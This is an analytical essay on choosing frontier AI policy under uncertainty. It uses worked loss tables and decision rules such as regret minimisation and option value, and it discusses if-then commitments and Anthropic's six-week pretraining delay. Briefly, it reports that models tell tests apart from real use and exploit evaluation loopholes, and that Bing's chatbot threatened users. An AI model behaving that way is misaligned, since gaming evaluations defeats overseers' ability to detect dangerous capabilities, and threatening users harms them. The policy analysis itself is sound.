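A government has to choose a policy on frontier AI before it knows whether developers will catch the next serious failure in time. It can still work out which choice makes sense under which beliefs. Economists and statisticians have several methods for this, which sometimes lead to different choices.

### Three policies and two futures

Suppose the government considers only two futures. Under continuity, AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, and officials can deal with harms as they appear. Under discontinuity, AI systems take over most AI research and improve much faster than institutions can respond. The table gives an invented loss for each policy in each future.

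| Policy | Loss under continuity | Loss under discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed under ordinary law | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict strongly | 20 | 30 |
| Prepare with triggers | 3 | 45 |

Strong restrictions lead to a loss of 20 under continuity because people go without medicines and services that AI would have provided. They still leave a loss of 30 under discontinuity because other countries may continue developing AI. Preparing leads to a loss of only 3 under continuity, from spending on evaluators and legal work. Under discontinuity, the loss from preparing is 15 greater than the loss from restricting at the start, because the government acts only once a sign appears.

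If w is the probability of discontinuity, the expected loss is 100w for proceeding, 20 + 10w for restricting and 3 + 42w for preparing. Proceeding and preparing have the same expected loss when w is about 5 percent (58w = 3), and preparing and restricting have the same expected loss when w is about 53 percent (32w = 17). Between those values, preparing has the lowest expected loss. At 20 percent, for example, the expected losses are 20 for proceeding, 22 for restricting and 11.4 for preparing.

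People who disagree widely about AI can therefore agree on the policy. Laplace's rule put the chance of AGI within ten years between 12 and almost 50 percent, depending on what counted as one attempt. Even if AGI were certain to bring a discontinuity, preparing would be the best choice at either probability.

The losses matter as much as the probability, and they depend partly on values. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might multiply every loss under discontinuity by ten. Restricting then becomes the best policy once w passes about 10 percent, or about 0.1 percent if the multiplier is a thousand. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases soon might instead double the loss from restricting under continuity to 40. Restricting is then best only if w is above 71 percent.

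### If the warning fails

Preparing works only if a sign appears, somebody notices it and the government acts in time. Otherwise the government has paid for the preparations and is almost as exposed as if it had done nothing. If the loss under discontinuity is therefore 90 instead of 45, the expected loss from preparing is 3 + 87w. Preparing then beats proceeding only if w is above 23.1 percent, and beats restricting only if w is below 22.1 percent. No probability meets both conditions, so preparing is never the best policy in this case.

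It loses by very little, and a government would normally face some chance of failure rather than certain failure. The next table shows how the case for preparing weakens as the warning becomes less reliable.

| Chance that the warning works | Expected loss from preparing, under discontinuity | Preparing is best if w is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 5% and 53% |
| 80% | 54 | 6% and 41% |
| 50% | 67.5 | 8% and 31% |
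| 20% | 81 | 14% and 25% |
| 0% | 90 | Never best |

A warning works only if tests reveal the dangerous ability, evaluators report it, ministers use their powers and companies obey. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier steps succeed, the whole chain works about 66 percent of the time. Preparing is then the best choice when the probability of discontinuity is between 7 and 36 percent. If a reliable warning system also set off needless restrictions one time in five under continuity, the loss from preparing in that case would rise from 3 to 7, and preparing would be best between 11 and 46 percent.

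Tests are already a weak safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, warns that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can also miss things, so an exercise that finds nothing does not show that the risk is low.

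### Weighting rival models

A minister who wants a figure for w can treat precedent and long-horizon reasoning as two models and give each a weight. Suppose the chance of discontinuity is 2 percent under a model drawn from past technologies and 60 percent under a model of recursive self-improvement. With weights of 70 and 30 percent, w is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 19.4 percent. Almost all of that figure comes from the second model, so refining the first would hardly change it. Halving the second model's weight lowers w to about 11 percent, which still favours preparing.

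The minister can change the weights as evidence arrives, without having to choose one side. But the method requires a reasonably complete list of models, and if two of them share a doubtful assumption, the minister may count that assumption twice.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities have no foundation, but this matters less here because the minister only has to judge whether w is between 5 and 53 percent. A more serious objection is their suspicion that restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, which they repeat in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, the loss from restricting under discontinuity might be 110 instead of 30. Restricting would then be worse than proceeding in both futures, so no value of w could justify it.

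### Minimising regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have in that future. Proceeding has a regret of 0 under continuity and 70 under discontinuity. Restricting has regrets of 20 and 0, and preparing has 3 and 15. A decision-maker following the rule would therefore choose preparing, whose largest regret is 15.

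A minister who follows this rule ignores how likely each future is. Suppose the list gains a third future, a discontinuity that comes without warning, in which preparing leads to a loss of 90. The largest regret from preparing rises to 60, so the minister chooses to restrict, for which the largest regret is 20. The minister would make the same choice whether the chance of this third future were one in two or one in a million.

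The ranking can also change when somebody proposes a policy that nobody will adopt. If an adviser adds a worldwide emergency halt, with losses of 60 under continuity and 10 under discontinuity, the smallest possible loss under discontinuity falls from 30 to 10, and the largest regret from preparing rises from 15 to 35. The largest regret from restricting stays at 20, so restricting becomes the recommended policy, although the losses from preparing and restricting haven't changed. Herman Chernoff, another statistician, raised this objection in 1954. Because of this problem, the rule is more useful for spotting a policy that could go badly wrong, such as proceeding, than for choosing between two policies whose regrets are close.

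### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a different method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions that the bad outcomes share. They then revise the policy to handle those conditions and test it again. When RAND researchers tried this on a California water agency's plan, they found that the plan would do badly mainly if the climate became drier, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could watch for those conditions and add to its plan if they developed.

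A minister might reject any policy that could lead to a loss above 50. Proceeding could, and so could preparing if the warning failed, so analysts would try to make the warning more reliable. Suppose one team of evaluators would catch the danger 70 percent of the time, and adding a second, equally good team working independently would raise that to 91 percent. The expected loss from preparing under discontinuity would fall from 58.5 to about 49. If the second team adds 2 to the loss in either future, it is worth hiring when w is above roughly 21 percent.

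Water planners have rainfall records and well-tested models of rivers, but nobody has a comparable model linking an AI law to its effects, so a thousand simulated futures might all share one mistaken assumption. The simulations also leave out whatever the analysts have not thought of.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a simpler form of robustness. They want governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This works well for choosing among small measures, but it gives less guidance when every choice, including doing nothing, could do serious harm in some future.

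### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked in 1974 how a society should decide whether to develop wild land. It can preserve the land now and build later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. They showed that a society that expects to learn more about the land's value should require a higher expected benefit before building, even if it doesn't mind risk.

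The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that publication brings benefits worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it does harm worth 30. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of testing would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefits to 9. The company could then wait and publish only if testing showed the model was safe. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, which is 5.2 more than publishing now.

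If the year of testing taught the company nothing, waiting would lower the expected value from 2 to 1.2. Keeping an option open is valuable only if someone will learn something and can act on it. Delay can also close options, for instance if a rival gains a lead that nobody can reverse or patients die before a treatment arrives. Laws can be hard to undo as well, because companies and officials organise their work around them.

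*When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines option value with the record of forecasts in a proposed "evidence ladder". Longtermists would first publish scored forecasts on near-term questions, such as how many countries will adopt a safety standard. They would then link the questions into chains, so that each result changes the next forecast. Until an idea had passed both stages, any long-term commitment based on it would have to be reversible. Even after that, the commitment would have an expiry date, and a citizens' jury would review it every eight to ten years.

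The essay also gives a formula for how far ahead to plan. If the reliability of a forecast h years ahead is e^(−kh) and the stakes grow exponentially at a rate g, the value of acting on the forecast is proportional to e^((g − k)h). Looking further ahead is therefore worth more if g is greater than k. If the stakes grow in proportion to h instead, the value is highest for forecasts 1/k years ahead, which is 20 years when k is 0.05.

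The peak depends on the assumption that reliability falls exponentially. In Bernard's study of development programmes, the error grew roughly linearly with h, which gives a reliability of V/(V + ch) for some constant c. Multiplying this reliability by h gives a value that rises towards a ceiling and never peaks. The essay suggests measuring k from old forecasts of AI benchmarks. That would be worth doing, though benchmarks are the part of AI's future that people already forecast best.

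### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy programme on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They draw on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared resilience with three other ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, and making people pay for harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two are poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. They sort the measures they support into four categories.

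| Category | Examples | Effect if AI proves very hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Protecting against specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
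| Spreading AI and control over it | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators | Could make control harder |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three categories "no regret" policies. These help in either future, though they have costs (preparing costs 3 in the worked example). For now, Narayanan and Kapoor would also cautiously pursue the fourth, while getting ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

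That readiness helps little with open releases, because nobody can take them back. A government could change course more easily on other measures in the category, such as giving hospitals and software companies early access to a model through its developer. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports trying those first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that restrictions also have lasting effects, because a market that shrinks to two or three companies may stay that way.

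Narayanan and Kapoor warn that compromise is "unlikely to work" when a measure helps in one future and does harm in the other. Their main example is nonproliferation, or limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. If superintelligent systems might escape control, nonproliferation helps because governments can watch a few developers more easily than hundreds. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a few systems. They compare this dependence to that of the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

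Suppose the government tries a weak licensing scheme as a compromise. It drives out small developers, causing a loss of 12 under continuity, but enough powerful models still spread to cause a loss of 80 under discontinuity. The expected loss is 12 + 68w. The scheme is better than proceeding only if w is above 37.5 percent and better than strong restrictions only if w is below 14 percent, so it is never the best choice. Preparing can do better because the government carries out the expensive part only if the signs appear, rather than imposing a weaker restriction whether or not they do.

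Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, restricting powerful AI to a few American companies might hold back everyone else for about a year. That could be long enough to repair vulnerable software before attackers get the same tools, but it is a weak basis for a permanent policy.

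### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky describes a form of trigger commitment for AI developers. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the developer must delay release, or even development, until specified protections are in place. In Karnofsky's main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is making sure that users cannot easily get the model to give that guidance.

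People who disagree about whether or when such an ability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. Someone who expects continuity gives up little by agreeing, because they don't expect the trigger to be met. This is why, in the worked example, preparing appeals to people with such different values of w.

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several of these frameworks include if-then commitments. But most such measures are voluntary, and nobody has an established way to check a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model. A company that sets its own trigger, runs the test and decides how to respond can weaken the commitment at any of those steps.

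A legally binding trigger can still come too late. Suppose the trigger is AI completing two-week software projects, and serious danger begins when it can complete eight-week ones. The time horizon has to double twice between those points, which takes 14 months if it doubles every seven months and eight months if it doubles every four. A legislature that waited for the trigger before passing a law with the draft SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would be too late in both cases. It would have to create the powers in advance and let the trigger determine only when they are used.

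### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentioned two kinds of rules that might reduce the dilemma. Some trigger protective measures when new evidence of danger appears, and others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. When the evidence is unclear, the first kind lets the developer go ahead, while the second makes it wait. A government that distrusts its own ability to detect danger has a reason to prefer the second kind for the most capable models, although it would sometimes delay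 harmless ones.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding more evidence can itself distort policy. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to reveal. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. It is easier to count a model's openly racist statements than to find subtle bias in how it describes people. And a dangerous system may have a clean record until its first disaster, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did for nine flights.

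Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's long campaign for more research before regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that any particular call is one.

Casper and colleagues' most useful proposal is to treat two types of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning a kind of model. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to pass reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Britain and the United States had fully adopted only one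 of them, a government institute for studying AI.

They think mistakenly requiring some extra paperwork would do practically no harm. That seems right for registration, but less so for outside risk assessments of every frontier model, which take skilled people away from other safety work. They also point out that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that could later count against them in court. A reporting rule can overcome this only if officials check the reports and punish omissions.

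People with very different views on AI policy support rules of this kind. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor as examples of people who want strong evidence before governments act, yet Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers require frontier developers to report more of what they know. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. The AI Futures Project, which wants a much greater slowdown than Amodei does, supports all three requirements. These measures would give a government better information when it has to decide how strongly to restrict AI.

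### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year had followed failures, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's delay.

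*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei would like a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model without waiting for harm, as the case for early action requires. But the delay was not the kind of trigger commitment Karnofsky describes. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company set that standard itself and will judge whether it has met it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could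 last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

Outsiders have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks refining those models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected large losses. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though.

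Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model has the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this is slightly too low. By that estimate, at least nine tenths of the delay does nothing to postpone those capabilities. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have discovered in the meantime.

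| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model than the six-week delay because a company can repeat it with every new frontier AI system, and because it slows the process in which each system helps build the next. All these figures are medians from very wide distributions, and they come from a model in which AI dramatically speeds up its own development. Someone who expects progress to depend mostly on slow experiments and institutions would have less reason to care about either kind of delay.

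Amodei and the AI Futures Project are partly measuring different things. The estimate of two or three days is for how much later dangerous abilities will arrive, and it leaves out how well protected the model will be when they do. If six weeks of security work halved the chance that someone steals the model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrived no later. Nobody outside the company has published a measurement of this security benefit.

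They also disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland writes that getting them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If Lifland is right, six weeks is far too short, and the worked example's figure of 45 for preparing is too low, because a government that waits for a sign will not have years left to respond.

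A government could make a future delay of this kind easier to judge. It could require the company to state in advance which security and alignment tests it must pass before training starts, and let the evaluators working inside the company publish whether it passed. If the company started training after failing a test, the government would know it could not rely on voluntary commitments.
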